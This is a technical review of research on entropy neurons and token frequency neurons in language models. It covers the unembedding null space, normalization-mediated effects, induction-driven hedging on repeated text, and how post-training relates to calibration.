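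The changes in the bottom band moved the logits less than the random changes did. The squared length of the logit change was 0.09 to 0.29 times as large. But they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much, as measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. In the two Qwen models, for example, the KL divergence was 3.5 and 4.1 times as large.

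| Effect, range over the ten models | Bottom band | Random, same length |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in which the most probable token changed | 25% to 48% | 10% to 29% |
| Fall in accuracy of the top prediction, in percentage points | 3 to 20 | at most 4 |

Replacing the bottom-band component also raised the average loss by 0.17 to 1.23 nats, but very unevenly across documents. In the median document, the loss rose about as much as it did under the random changes. The 10% of documents with the largest excess over the random changes accounted for 63% to 115% of the total excess. A figure above 100% means that the other documents had a negative excess when added together.

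HARP, a paper on detecting hallucinations, also tested removing such directions and reported that the top-ranked tokens keep their places. When Xu repeated the removal in Llama-3.1-8B, the most probable token stayed first in 47% of documents, compared with 68% after random removals of the same length. HARP used different prompts and scoring, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Why the bottom band matters for prediction

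This seems to happen because likely tokens differ from each other along these directions. For each document, Xu took the unembedding rows of the two most probable tokens and measured how much of their squared difference lies in the bottom band. A random direction would have 5% of its squared length there. For the two most probable tokens, the share was usually several times higher, for example 18% to 28% at earlier positions in the web documents. For two tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, it was below 5%.

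Most of this is a general property of common tokens. Pairs sampled according to how often the model predicts them had a share 7.2 to 10.8 times that of pairs sampled uniformly. For the leading candidates in a particular document, the share was higher by a further factor of 1.29 to 1.59. The singular values barely reflect these differences because every token counts equally in them, including tens of thousands that the model rarely predicts.

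Xu also swapped bottom-band components between documents, choosing donors whose most probable token was the recipient's second choice. If the band helps decide between the two tokens, the swap should move the recipient's prediction towards the donor's. It did so in nine models, closing a median of 15% to 54% of the log-odds gap beyond what random swaps closed. In Qwen3-8B the median was 13%, with an uncertainty interval that included zero.

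The contents of the residual stream add to the effect. In eight of the ten models, the change in the bottom band had 2.8 to 5.6 times the squared length of the random changes before Xu rescaled them, so the stream varies unusually strongly in these directions. Within the band, it also tends to vary along the directions that most affect the prediction.

### Small is not the same as zero

These results limit the null-space account more than they contradict it. Most of Xu's bottom band is not close to null. The mean squared singular value in the band is 0.31 to 0.41 times the average over all directions, so a typical singular value there is still more than half the usual size. The band also has no natural edge, because its largest singular value is within 0.3% of the next one up. Xu also replaced everything the stream carries in the band, a much larger intervention than ablating one neuron.

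The unembedding is certain to ignore a direction only if the direction's singular value is zero. When the final hidden state moves one unit along $v_i$, the squared logit changes over all tokens sum to $\sigma_i^2$. If the whole effect fell on two tokens, their log-odds could change by up to $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_i$. For a typical pair, the change is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_i/\sqrt{N}$, which for GPT-2's vocabulary is 224 times smaller. A direction with a singular value 100 times smaller than usual could therefore, in the worst case, still affect one pair of tokens more than an ordinary direction affects an ordinary pair. To know whether a direction with a nonzero singular value matters, one has to measure its fixed-scale effect on actual predictions.

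The Qwen models contain both near-null directions and directions that are only weak. RMSNorm applies the learned weight $\gamma$ only after dividing by the final scale. On a few coordinates, $\gamma$ is close to zero, so the stream's values there add to the scale but are then multiplied by almost zero. This produces two near-null directions in Qwen3-8B's bottom band and three in Qwen3-1.7B's. These directions accounted for 43% of the squared length of the band's change in Qwen3-8B and 38% in Qwen3-1.7B.

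When Xu excluded these near-null directions and compared the rest of the band with random changes of the same length, the effect on the prediction rose from 3.5 and 4.1 times the random effect to 7.7 and 8.5 times. The near-null directions had accounted for much of the length but very little of the direct effect, which is the property an entropy neuron depends on. The other directions in the band had strong direct effects despite their small singular values. Xu did not examine whether any neurons in the Qwen models write to the near-null directions.

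For GPT-2, the evidence that entropy neurons write to nearly null directions is fairly good. GPT-2 Small's singular values drop sharply, and when Baroni and colleagues ablated three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium with fixed divisors, neither the entropy nor the loss changed. This means the three neurons had no noticeable direct effect in that model.

The case is weaker for models such as Pythia, whose singular values decline smoothly. A neuron in such a model could have a high $\rho$ and a low LogitVar and still directly shift the odds between the most likely tokens, because neither score gives likely tokens extra weight. Xu did not test individual neurons, so this is a prediction.

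Xu's experiments also don't show how much of a change's effect comes through the final scale. When the scale was recomputed, changing the bottom band still affected the prediction more than random changes of the same length did. But random changes also alter the length of the stream, so this comparison does not isolate the scale's effect. Measuring that effect requires applying the same ablation twice, once with the scale held fixed and once with it recomputed.

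## How much of these neurons' effect runs through the normalization?

The output weights of GPT-2's entropy neurons point in directions that barely affect the unembedding's output, so these neurons should act mostly through the final normalization scale. Stolfo and colleagues tested this on ordinary text by ablating each neuron twice, once letting the scale change and once holding it fixed. In GPT-2 Small, holding the scale fixed removed about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect on the loss. In the Pythia and Gemma models, it removed less than half.

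### One ablation, measured twice

Let $n_i$ be a neuron's activation on some token, $\bar{n}_i$ its average over a sample of text, and $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ its output weights. Mean ablation changes the final residual stream from $x$ to

$$x^{-i} = x + (\bar{n}_i - n_i)\,w_{\mathrm{out}}$$

Write $\mathcal{L}(x, s)$ for the loss on the next token when the stream is $x$ and the normalization divides by $s$. The recomputed-scale effect compares the normal loss with the loss after ablation, using the scale that belongs to the altered stream:

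$$E_{\mathrm{rec}} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathcal{L}(x, s(x)) - \mathcal{L}(x^{-i}, s(x^{-i}))\bigr|$$

The fixed-scale effect uses the same altered stream but the original scale:

$$E_{\mathrm{fix}} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathcal{L}(x, s(x)) - \mathcal{L}(x^{-i}, s(x))\bigr|$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. Only the divisor stays fixed in the second formula, and LayerNorm still subtracts the mean of the altered stream. The absolute values are needed because an entropy neuron raises the loss on some tokens and lowers it on others, so signed changes would partly cancel. The mediated share is the fraction of the effect that disappears when the scale can't respond:

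$$1 - \frac{E_{\mathrm{fix}}}{E_{\mathrm{rec}}}$$

Suppose a neuron's activity lengthens the stream from 10 to 12.5 and also adds 0.1 directly to the second token's logit. Its average activation is zero, so mean ablation removes both contributions.

| | Logits | Loss if the first token is correct | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 3.2, 1.6, 0 | 0.217 | |
| Ablated, scale fixed | 3.2, 1.5, 0 | 0.202 | 0.016 |
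| Ablated, scale recomputed | 4, 1.875, 0 | 0.129 | 0.088 |

On this token the mediated share is 82%.

Mean ablation measures only the effect of variation in a neuron's activation. If a neuron added the same large vector at every position, replacing its activation with the average would change nothing. The test could therefore miss much of the effect of the nearly always active neurons that Katz and Belinkov describe.

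### What the share can and cannot show

Mediation analysis, the statistical method behind this test, also defines an indirect effect. To measure it, one would set the scale to its post-ablation value and leave the rest of the computation unchanged. Stolfo and colleagues preferred the share because a neuron can have both a large indirect effect and a large direct one. For instance, a neuron with big weights that strongly boosts one token's logit also increases the norm of the residual stream.

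Suppose a token-boosting neuron has an effect of 0.40 when the normalization scale is held fixed and 0.45 when it is recomputed, while an entropy neuron has effects of 0.01 and 0.05. Recomputing the scale adds 0.05 for the token-boosting neuron and 0.04 for the entropy neuron, so ranking by the added amount would wrongly put the token-boosting neuron first. The mediated share, which is the added amount divided by the total effect, is 11% for the token-boosting neuron and 80% for the entropy neuron. But a neuron with almost no total effect can also have a high share, so the share is only informative alongside the size of the total effect.

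The share is also a lower bound. Let $d$ be the change in loss on one token with the scale fixed, and $m$ the further change when the scale responds. The total change is $d + m$, and $|d + m|$ can't exceed $|d| + |m|$. Averaging over tokens gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,|m| \ge E_{\mathrm{rec}} - E_{\mathrm{fix}}$$

A share of 80% therefore means that the changes due to the scale are, on average, at least 80% as large as the total effect.

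The changes caused by the scale, $m$, can be much larger than the share suggests if $d$ and $m$ often have opposite signs. Suppose $d$ is 0.03 on two tokens, while $m$ is 0.04 on one and −0.04 on the other. The total changes are 0.07 and −0.01, with an average size of 0.04, so the share is only 25%, even though the scale caused the larger change on both tokens. If $d$ and $m$ cancel often enough, the share is negative.

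### The result in GPT-2 Small

Stolfo and colleagues ran the test on 25,600 tokens of C4, a large collection of web text, and compared six entropy neurons with 100 randomly selected neurons. The two effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons but differed substantially for the entropy neurons, where the fixed-scale effect was sometimes only a small fraction of the recomputed-scale effect.

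Randomly selected neurons mostly have weights of ordinary size, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the weights' size from the effect of their direction. A second comparison, across all the neurons in the last layer, helps separate the two. The neurons with the highest $\rho$, the share of a neuron's output weights that lies in the effective null space, also had the highest mediated shares.

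Some of that relationship follows from the definitions, because a neuron that writes only in unread directions can't have an effect when the normalization scale is held fixed. The definitions don't guarantee that it has an effect when the scale is recomputed, but the experiment shows that these neurons do affect the loss on ordinary text.

LLaMA2 7B can also be used to check the direct effect, because its normalization has no bias, so rescaling alone can never change which token comes first. Stolfo and colleagues ablated its last-layer neurons on 4,000 tokens and found a group for which a large share of the effect ran through the normalization. Ablating these neurons changed the entropy but rarely the top prediction, so their direct effects must usually have been too small to reorder the leading tokens.

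The fixed-divisor models of Baroni and colleagues also support the view that the effect runs through the normalization. After constants replaced the divisors in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, ablating the top three entropy neurons had almost no effect on the loss. If the normalization mediates 80% of the effect, one might expect about a fifth to remain. These three neurons may depend on the scale more than the average entropy neuron does, or the fine-tuning that accompanied the replacement may have removed the direct part of the effect.

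### Why do models differ?

Stolfo and colleagues repeated the test on six other models, using fewer tokens for the larger ones (7,680 for LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 2B). Each model had some neurons that wrote mainly in the directions with the smallest singular values, but the share of these neurons' effect that ran through the normalization fell into two ranges. For GPT-2 Medium, they report a similar pattern without a figure.

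| Model | Parameters | Normalization | Mediated share of entropy neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | LayerNorm | about 80% |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | LayerNorm | about 80% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 7 billion | RMSNorm | about 80% |
| Pythia 410M and 1B | 410 million and 1 billion | LayerNorm | 30% to 40% |
| Gemma 2B | 2 billion | RMSNorm | 30% to 40% |

Neither model size nor the type of normalization explains the split. The models with low shares are neither the smallest nor the largest, and each range includes both a LayerNorm model and an RMSNorm model. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training settings are responsible. Dropout is one candidate, but their test of it did not measure how much of the neurons' effect runs through the normalization.

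The shape of the unembedding could also affect the share. For most of these models, the researchers counted the bottom 1% of singular directions as the null space, whether or not the singular values dropped sharply there. If Pythia's weakest directions matter as much for likely tokens as Xu's experiments suggest, neurons that write to them have sizeable fixed-scale effects and therefore lower shares. This could help explain the Pythia result, but Xu tested neither Gemma nor LLaMA2. The share could also be lower when $d$ and $m$ have opposite signs, but we can't tell from the published averages how often that happens.

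There is some evidence that training matters even when the architecture stays the same. As a control, Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small for 300 steps and GPT-2 Medium for 500 with normalization left in place. Ablating the same entropy neurons then changed the loss less than it had in the original models. The neurons still had large weights and low logit variance, though the null space had become slightly smaller. The team measured the effect only with the normalization scale recomputed, so it is unclear whether the share that runs through the normalization changed. The cause of the variation between models remains unknown.

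### Evidence from newer models

Later studies have mostly identified entropy neurons in newer models by their weights. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares base models with their post-trained versions, which have been trained further to become assistants. It selects the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights, then takes the ten of those with the lowest LogitVar. The two versions had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so the paper infers that these neurons can't explain the versions' different levels of confidence.

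That inference is weak, because the neurons' activations and the rest of the residual stream could change even if the neurons' output weights do not. In the fixed-divisor models of Baroni and colleagues, the same neurons kept their characteristic weights but lost their effect.

*Context Copying Modulation* ablates the neurons it selects in models including Phi-1.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, but without a fixed-scale control. Each prompt states something false, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and the model then completes the same statement. Some of Phi-1.5's answers matched neither the prompt nor what the model had learned in training. Ablating twelve entropy neurons switched 2.5% of these to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. In Llama-3-8B, ablating the entropy neurons switched 6.2% of such answers.

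These switches are evidence of a direct effect. The models always chose the most probable token, so an answer could change only if the top token changed. Llama-3-8B has no bias in its final normalization or unembedding, so rescaling can't reorder its tokens. The neurons selected in that model must therefore do something besides rescaling, though we can't tell from this how much of their effect on the loss is direct.

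Two other studies hold the scale fixed, but for components other than entropy neurons. Sun and colleagues do so for directions in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) fixes the denominator of every LayerNorm in GPT-2 Small to study attention heads. None of these studies reports what share of entropy neurons' effect runs through the normalization in a newer model.

### Token frequency neurons

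A neuron can also change confidence by shifting each token's logit according to how common the token is. When the context gives little information about the next token, a reasonable prediction is the unigram distribution, in which each token's probability is its frequency in the training text. Stolfo and colleagues studied this in Pythia 410M, whose training text is public. The model's predictions tended to be closer to the unigram distribution when their entropy was higher.

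If $f_t$ is the frequency of token $t$, the frequency direction is the vector of log frequencies, shifted to average zero:

$$v_t = \log f_t - \frac{1}{N}\sum_u \log f_u$$

This direction has one entry per token, so it lies in the space of logits and not in the residual stream. Adding $c\,v$ to the logits multiplies each probability by a power of the token's frequency, after which the softmax makes the total 1 again:

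$$p_t' \propto p_t\, f_t^{\,c}$$

A positive $c$ favours common tokens and a negative $c$ favours rare ones. Unlike a change of temperature, this shift can alter the ranking of tokens. Suppose a rare token leads a common one by odds of 7.4 to 1, and the common token is 100 times as frequent. With $c = 0.2$ the odds fall to 2.9 to 1, and with $c = 0.5$ the common token becomes the more likely of the two.

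To find neurons that work this way, Stolfo and colleagues adapted their ablation test. They replaced a neuron's activation with its mean, computed the new logits $\ell^{-i}$, and then restored the component along $v$ to its value in the original logits $\ell$:

$$\tilde{\ell}^{-i} = \ell^{-i} + \frac{(\ell - \ell^{-i})\cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v$$

If a neuron acts mainly along the frequency direction, this correction should undo most of the change in loss. The share of the effect that runs through this direction is again one minus the ratio of the corrected effect to the total effect. It was about 60% for some neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so for that model the researchers estimated frequencies from 500 million tokens of a similar collection of web text.

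In Pythia 1B, ablating these token frequency neurons changed the distance to the unigram distribution about as much as ablating entropy neurons did. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the entropy neurons had a much larger effect. This could mean that Pythia relies less on the final scale to control confidence, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

The test doesn't fully separate the two mechanisms, because the final scale can still change during it. If an entropy neuron shrinks all the logits by a fifth, their component along $v$ also shrinks by a fifth, and the correction restores that component. A neuron that only rescales the logits can therefore appear to act partly through the frequency direction. Holding the scale fixed during the test would remove this overlap.

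*The Direction of Ignorance*, by Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), gives better evidence that this mechanism can work without the scale. They fitted a single residual-stream direction that the unembedding turns into approximate log token frequencies, and found one in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. In Llama-3.2-3B, they changed the component along this direction after the final normalization, so the change could not affect the scale. Increasing the component moved the predictions steadily towards the unigram distribution, while random changes of the same size made almost no difference.

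### Lowering confidence by suppressing common tokens

Neuron 23.417, number 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M, is a token frequency neuron. Raising its activation lowers confidence and brings the predictions closer to the unigram distribution. This is surprising because the projection of its output weights onto the frequency direction is negative, so the neuron suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones.

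Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model, on average, favours common tokens more than their frequencies justify. Suppose three tokens have frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the model predicts them with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. Adding the frequency direction with $c = -0.5$ lowers the probability of the most common token and brings the prediction to about 60%, 30% and 10%. The entropy rises from about 0.75 to about 0.9.

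This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred the model's bias from the neuron's behaviour and did not measure it separately. Liu and colleagues found the more intuitive pattern in Llama-3.2-3B, where boosting common tokens moves predictions towards the unigram distribution. The two models may differ in how strongly they already favour common tokens. In Llama-3.1-70B, the component along the fitted direction became slightly negative once the context was informative, so it then worked against common tokens.

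Liu and colleagues argue that their direction fully accounts for token frequency neurons. On their account, a neuron, attention head or outside intervention changes the model's reliance on word frequencies exactly to the extent that it writes along this direction. They also show that the direction is spread over many coordinates of the residual stream. In the Llama and Pythia models, its ten largest coordinates contain only 15% to 34% of its squared length. But an MLP neuron writes to all the coordinates, so a single neuron could still write almost entirely along this direction.

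Their account also leaves out the final scale. They measure the component along the frequency direction after normalization, so its size depends on the length of the whole stream. An entropy neuron that shrinks the logits by 20% also shrinks this component by 20%, even if the neuron writes nothing along that direction.

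## When do entropy neurons act, and what do they achieve?

GPT-2 Small's strongest entropy neuron, number 2378 in the last layer, slightly raises the loss when the model is right and lowers it considerably when the model is confidently wrong. The neuron becomes much more active when text repeats. The evidence for larger models is more limited, and no study has shown that entropy neurons explain why chatbots are often overconfident.

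### Hedging on single tokens

To see what neuron 2378 does on ordinary text, Stolfo and colleagues clipped its activation so that it never rose above its average, then compared the loss on each token with and without clipping.

Clipping slightly lowered the loss on tokens the model had predicted well, and raised it on tokens where the loss was already high. In one passage of web text, the model reaches the token "Mes" and confidently predicts "otherapy", which would make "Mesotherapy", but the text continues differently. The neuron activates strongly here, which reduces the loss.

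An entropy neuron's activation can depend only on the context, because the correct next token isn't in the model's input yet. Lowering the model's confidence therefore reduces the average loss if its confident predictions are wrong often enough in similar contexts. Suppose the model gives its top prediction a probability of 95% and a single alternative 5%, and the neuron shrinks the logits by a fifth. The probability of the top prediction falls to 91%. This raises the loss by 0.04 if the prediction is right and lowers it by 0.55 if it is wrong, so the average loss falls if more than about 7% of such predictions are wrong.

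Stolfo and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaMA2 7B. Clipping its strongest entropy neuron, number 3228 in the last layer, made the model more confident. The loss fell on correct predictions and rose on incorrect ones.

Entropy neurons can have a tiny effect on the loss when it is averaged over many tokens. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three in GPT-2 Medium, entropy fell by more than 3% but the loss changed by only 0.1%. The neurons could still be useful, because in a model that is well calibrated overall, a slight rescaling lowers the loss on some tokens and raises it by nearly as much on others. The benefit of lowering confidence would appear in contexts where the model would otherwise be overconfident.

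Some entropy neurons are active much more often than others. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) counted how often each neuron in GPT-2 Small's last layer had an activation above 0.1 in absolute value on Wikipedia articles. Among the entropy neurons, neuron 2378 exceeded this threshold on 5.7% of tokens, neuron 584 on 6.2%, and neuron 2123 on 71%.

Balogh interprets neurons 2378 and 584 as a pair that suppresses wrong candidates. But both write almost entirely in directions that have little direct effect on the logits, so they are poorly suited to suppressing particular tokens. Hedging would also lower the probability of a wrong leading candidate, and Balogh's experiments did not distinguish between the two explanations.

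Another of Balogh's results fits the hedging account better. Setting a group of five neurons to zero, including the entropy neurons 2123 and 2910, raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) by only 0.2% overall. Perplexity rose by 2.4% on text that was hard to predict and fell by 0.4% on easy text. This is only weak support, because the other three neurons are not known to be entropy neurons.

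### Repeated text

Language models are good at continuing a sequence that has already appeared once in the text. If "Mr. Smith" appears early in a document and "Mr." comes up again later, some attention heads attend to the token after the earlier "Mr." and raise the probability of "Smith". Researchers call this behaviour induction and these heads induction heads.

Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages from web text, showing it each passage twice in a row. During the second copy, the loss and entropy fell sharply. The entropy neurons' activations changed more than those of almost any other last-layer neurons, and the same was true in LLaMA2 7B. Four of the six entropy neurons they studied in GPT-2 Small (584, 2123, 2378 and 2910) changed substantially.

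The team then clipped one neuron at a time during the second copy, using its average activation during the first copy as the limit. Clipping neuron 2378 produced the drop in entropy of up to 70% mentioned earlier, so the neuron had been keeping entropy up to about three times as high as it would otherwise have been. The absolute drop is smaller than the percentage suggests, because entropy is already low during the second copy.

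In this artificial setting, hedging mostly hurts the model's predictions, because the second copy always matches the first. In real documents, different text often follows a repeated phrase. Stolfo and colleagues therefore also tested 1,000 passages of web text in which a six-token sequence naturally repeats. Neuron 2378 again had the largest effect, but clipping it lowered entropy by at most 20%.

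The effect may be smaller because the repeats are shorter, not because the text is natural. A run of six tokens is much weaker evidence of copying than a run of 100, and neuron 2378 becomes more active as a repeat goes on. Testing artificial repeats of six tokens could separate the effect of length from that of natural text.

Neuron 2870, by contrast, activates strongly on the first few tokens of a repeat and then less strongly. Clipping it lowers entropy on both artificial and natural repeats, so this neuron also makes the model less confident. The timing makes sense because there is little evidence at the start of a repeat that an exact copy will follow. For example, the second "Mr." might introduce someone other than Smith.

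It is less obvious why neuron 2378 lowers confidence most when copying is most reliable. Stolfo and colleagues believe it offsets overconfidence, which would be useful if induction heads push the logits too far. Clipping the neuron on natural repeats and comparing the average loss with the average entropy would test this. If the loss were higher than the entropy, the model would be overconfident without the neuron.

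Token frequency neurons, which shift the logits of common tokens relative to rare ones, can make a model more confident on repeated text. In Pythia 410M, clipping neurons 87, 417 and 3412 during the second copy of the text raised entropy, so they had been making the model more confident. On ordinary text, however, neuron 417 lowers confidence. Neuron 417 suppresses common tokens, which could explain the difference. If the next token to copy is rare, suppressing its common competitors makes the prediction more certain.

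### What activates the neurons during a repeat

Induction heads mostly attend to the first token of the text when there is nothing to copy. Stolfo and colleagues therefore switched a head off by forcing it to attend only to the first token, then measured the entropy neurons' activations during the second copy of a passage.

Of the three heads in GPT-2 Small that most reliably attend to the token after an earlier match, head 1 in layer 5 (L5H1) had the largest effect on neuron 2378. Switching it off cut the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Switching off L5H5 or L6H9 alone made little difference, but switching off all three brought the activation close to its level during the first copy. Switching off randomly chosen heads from the same layers, which also mostly attend to the first token but don't perform induction, had little effect.

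Neurons 584, 2123 and 2910 responded to L5H1 much as neuron 2378 did. L5H1 raises neuron 2870's activation on the first few tokens of a repeat but lowers it afterwards. Earlier research found that L5H1 specializes in long repeats, which could explain how the network distinguishes the start of a repeat from its continuation.

An induction head's output contains information about which token to copy, but it might also contain a general signal that the model is copying. To separate the two, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the head's output with its average over the second copies of many passages. The average keeps what the repeats have in common and loses most of the information about particular tokens.

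| Change to head L5H1 during the second copy | Average activation of neuron 2378 |
|---|---|
| None | about 9 |
| Output replaced with its average over repeats | about 8 |
| Attention forced onto the first token | about 4 |

Switching the head off lowers the activation by about 5, while replacing its output with the average lowers it by about 1. So roughly four fifths of the head's influence on the neuron comes from a signal that doesn't depend on the token being copied.

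This signal alone is not enough to activate the entropy neurons. When Stolfo and colleagues inserted the same average output during the first copy, before any repeat had occurred, the neurons barely responded. The researchers suggest that later components combine the signal with a second one, perhaps from heads that detect duplicate tokens, and activate the neurons only when both are present.

The intermediate steps are still unclear. To look for them, the team measured how much each earlier component contributes directly to each entropy neuron's input. Induction heads contribute strongly to neuron 2870 but not to the other five. For those five, the largest changes during a repeat came from head L11H8, in the last layer, and from MLP layers 8 to 10.

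For neurons that become more active during repeats, the direct contribution of the induction heads is often negative, yet ablating those heads makes the neurons less active. Something between the heads and the neurons must therefore reverse the sign. L11H8 and the three MLP layers are the obvious candidates, but Stolfo and colleagues did not ablate them to check.

### When the prompt contradicts what the model has learned

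If entropy neurons restrain the model when it copies, removing them might make it copy more. *Context Copying Modulation* tested this in GPT-2 Small and four larger models with up to 8 billion parameters. It used the false-statement prompts described earlier, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of".

To build the prompts, the study first recorded each model's answer to the unfinished sentence. It then made three prompts, each replacing that answer with one of the three alternatives of the same kind to which the model gave the lowest probability. A completion can therefore match the prompt ("Italy"), what the model learned in training ("France"), or neither ("Spain").

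The study then set the entropy neurons to their average activation over all the prompts and recorded which answers moved from one of these three categories to another. The share of answers that moved is the global transition score. For comparison, the study repeated the ablation with 100 random sets of last-layer neurons, each containing as many neurons as the entropy set.

The main result is that the score for entropy neurons ranks in the top 1% of scores for random sets in Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, and nearly does in GPT-2 Small. It ranks lower in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, as the study acknowledges. The scores are small in every model. In the last two columns, the figures in brackets are for random neurons.

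| Model | Answers that changed category | Rank among random sets (percentile) | Learned answer to prompt's answer | Neither to prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3% | 98 | 0.0% (1.2%) | 3.3% (0.4%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 92.5 | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.0% (0.7%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 99 | 0.4% (0.2%) | 2.5% (0.3%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 91 | 2.2% (0.6%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 99 | 0.5% (0.9%) | 6.2% (0.2%) |

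*Context Copying Modulation* concludes that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the prompt and favour what the model learned in training. The data support only part of this. In four of the five models, ablating entropy neurons did more than random ablation to switch answers to the prompt's version when they had matched neither the prompt nor the model's learned knowledge. But if entropy neurons protected learned knowledge, ablating them should also make the model switch from learned answers to the prompt's. This happened clearly in Mistral-7B and slightly in Phi-1.5. In GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B, fewer learned answers switched than after random ablation.

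The percentages also don't show how rare some of these answers were. In Llama-3-8B, the published rates imply that answers matching neither source made up at most about 2% of the total, so the 6.2% that switched is roughly one prompt in a thousand at most. Ablation also moved 0.4% of the prompt-matching answers to the learned answer. Because most of Llama-3-8B's answers matched the prompt, more answers moved away from the prompt's version than towards it, so ablating the neurons slightly reduced copying overall in this model.

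The results depend heavily on the value that replaces the neurons' activations. In Llama-3-8B, replacing them with their average changed 0.5% of answers, while using a value three standard deviations above the average changed 99.5%. In GPT-2 Small, using the most common activation value changed 93.8%. An intervention that changes nearly every answer has probably disrupted the model's predictions in general, so it is weak evidence of how the neurons normally handle conflicting information.

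### How could a rescaling neuron change the answer?

A neuron that only rescales the logits should not change a model's answer, because the models always chose the most probable token. In GPT-2, Pythia and Phi-1.5, however, the token biases mean that rescaling can reorder two nearly tied tokens. Llama-3-8B has no such biases, so every changed answer there must come from a direct effect on the logits. Holding its final scale fixed during the ablation would give exactly the same answers as letting the scale change.

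Even a small direct effect can reverse the order of two answers. If their logits are 10.00 and 9.98, a direct shift of 0.03 in the gap between them can be enough. The study's broad definition of the null space makes such effects more likely, because a neuron can write mostly into that space and still affect the logits of likely tokens.

So these neurons are not pure temperature controls, though they come fairly close. Replacing their activations with the average left at least 99% of answers in the same category. Similarly, Stolfo and colleagues found that ablating LLaMA2 7B's entropy neurons changes the entropy but rarely the top prediction. A small direct effect can change the answer when two candidates are nearly tied, but the experiment counted only the answers that switched, not how close the candidates were. If nearly all the switches happened in near-ties, the neurons would have no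 special role in choosing between the prompt and learned knowledge.

### Does post-training change entropy neurons?

Base models' token probabilities are generally well calibrated, but post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, usually makes calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews the evidence for this and finds that post-trained models are particularly overconfident when they judge their own answers.

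The same is true of whole answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* groups answers that mean the same thing and compares each group's probability with how often it is correct. Base models were well calibrated by this measure on a range of question-answering tasks. Instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, worsened their calibration, as did having them reason step by step before answering.

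*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* concludes that changes in entropy neurons can't explain why base and post-trained models differ in confidence. It compared five pairs of these models from the Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families, picking ten entropy neurons in each model. In every pair, the two models shared at least eight of the ten. A score that combines the length of a neuron's output weights with its LogitVar differed by less than 1% on average in four of the pairs, and by about 2% in the fifth.

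The selection rule is looser than the one Stolfo and colleagues used. It always keeps the ten large-weight neurons with the lowest LogitVar, even if none of the model's neurons regulate confidence. The study didn't check whether the selected neurons write in the effective null space or whether ablating them changes the entropy. The rule may also miss some entropy neurons, since those that *Context Copying Modulation* selected in Llama-3-8B had smaller output weights than the rest.

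The comparison also had little chance of finding a difference, because post-training usually changes a model's weights so little that almost any list of neurons chosen by their weights will look similar before and after. Still, the result makes it unlikely that post-training destroys the old entropy neurons or creates many new ones. To find out whether the neurons activate less often, or in different contexts, one would run both models on the same text, compare the neurons' activations, and ablate the neurons twice, first with the final scale held fixed and then with it recomputed.

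Such a change is plausible. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* explains the calibration of base models by local loss optimality, the idea that training would tend to find any simple adjustment to a model's confidence that could still lower its loss. An entropy neuron offers such an adjustment. If a base model is overconfident in a recognizable type of context, a stronger activation there lowers the loss. Post-training often rewards something other than accurate probabilities, such as answers that people prefer, so the pressure toward calibration could weaken. No one has yet tested whether entropy neurons respond to this change in training objective.

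### Reasoning models and stated confidence

Research from 2026 on reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, has found changes in confidence but has not linked them to entropy neurons. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) applied the unembedding to these models' internal states at every layer to see what each layer would have predicted. The entropy of these predictions stayed high through the early and middle layers, then dropped sharply in the final ones.

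Entropy neurons are in the last layer, so weaker hedging there could contribute to the drop in entropy. But the study didn't examine individual neurons, and it describes the pattern as common to language models. Some of the high entropy in the middle layers may also be an artefact, because training fits the unembedding to the final state and not to earlier ones.

The last layer is probably not the only place where models adjust their confidence. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, tracked calibration across the layers of several open-weight models and found a phase in the upper layers where the models correct their confidence. A change in calibration after post-training could therefore come from changes in several layers.

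Liu and colleagues report that reasoning models rely less on the overall frequency of tokens than the base models they come from. They also found that reducing this reliance in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved its results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while increasing it made them worse. Relying less on token frequency can make a model more confident without any change in its entropy neurons.

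The confidence a chatbot expresses in words is a different matter. When a chatbot says it is 90% sure, it generates the tokens "90%" like any others. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether these statements reflect only the probabilities of the answer's tokens or also draw on a separate assessment of the answer.

Entropy neurons probably have little influence on these statements. A last-layer neuron affects only the next-token prediction, so an entropy neuron that lowers confidence while the model writes its answer can affect later text only by changing which token is chosen. It could also be active when the model writes the percentage, but rescaling makes the choice of number more random without changing which number is most likely.

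This fits the findings of *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which traced inflated percentages in instruction-tuned models mainly to a small set of attention heads and MLP layers in the middle and later parts of the network. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for example, the highest-ranked attention heads were in layers 13 and 14, well before the last layer.

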